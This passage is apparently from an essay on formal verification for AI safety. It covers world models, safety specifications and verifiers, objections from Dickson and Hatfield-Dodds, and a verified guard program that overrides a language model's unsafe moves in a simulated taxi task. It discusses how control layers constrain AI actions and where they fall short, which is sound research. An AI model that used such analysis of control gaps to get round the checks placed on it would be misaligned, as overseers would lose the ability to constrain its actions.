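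The framework has three parts: a world model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier can prove that the system always meets the specification within the world model, give an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or estimate that limit with accuracy that improves with more computation. In this framework, BEAVER bounds the probability of a violation within a very small world model, which consists of one prompt and the rule for choosing tokens.

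A guarantee about what happens outside a text depends heavily on the world model. Take a delivery robot that moves at 2 metres per second and must stop within 1 metre of seeing a person. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the braking deceleration. If a is at least 3 metres per second squared in the world model, the robot stops within 0.67 metres and the property holds. On an oily floor where a is 1.5, the robot needs 1.33 metres and may hit someone, even though the proof is still valid for the world model.

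### Objections and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that this gap is usually too large to close. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly argues that proposals that depend on predicting biology would in effect require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

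Dalrymple and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. Under their definition, a world model must include everything relevant that could happen, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what will. The robot's world model could allow for deceleration as low as 1 metre per second squared. The robot would then need 2 metres to stop, so it would have to slow down to about 1.4 metres per second to meet the requirement. That is reasonable for a delivery robot. For a system that designs molecules, a world model that allows for everything biologists can't rule out might exclude nearly every useful design.

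Another reply is that engineers can choose systems that are easy to verify. A commenter under Dickson's LessWrong post, apparently Omohundro, wrote that general software may be impossible to verify but "we don't need to verify general software". The transformers that Somani rebuilt from checkable parts follow the same principle. But choosing a simpler system does not make the world any simpler. Another commenter, who strongly favours writing code that carries its own proofs, still called the proposals that Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic".

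The first comment also predicted that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and that this would make many safety applications possible. AI has since gone well beyond that level, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. But that proof started from a formal statement that experts had already vetted, and no comparable statement defines harm or deception. Better theorem provers therefore help most where the specification and the world model are already clear, as they are for a chip or a small simulated task.

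Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a learned distribution over specifications. This would reduce reliance on any single definition, but it would not protect against a kind of harm that all the specifications leave out. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, sees fundamental limits to specifying correct behaviour and reports a proof that even simplified checks of a system's own meaning are NP-complete. SAT solvers show that NP-complete problems can sometimes be solved in practice, but the right specification would still be hard to write even with a perfect solver.

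Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that developers could replace generally capable AI with formally verified software, because the result would be uncompetitive. However, Dalrymple and colleagues want a guarantee for the whole system, including its ordinary software and hardware, so the AI need not be verified if a verified component controls its actions. In another of the simulated tasks, a language model drives a taxi that must not run out of fuel. A short program could override any move that would leave too little fuel to reach the filling station. Proving that the taxi never runs out would require the map, the rate of fuel use and the program's rules, but not the language model's weights.

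This works for the taxi because a program can measure the taxi's position and fuel and prevent a bad move. When a language model gives a person medical or financial advice, the harm depends on what the person believes and does next. A guard could block certain words or topics, but it would need a reliable model of the person to guarantee that the advice does no harm.
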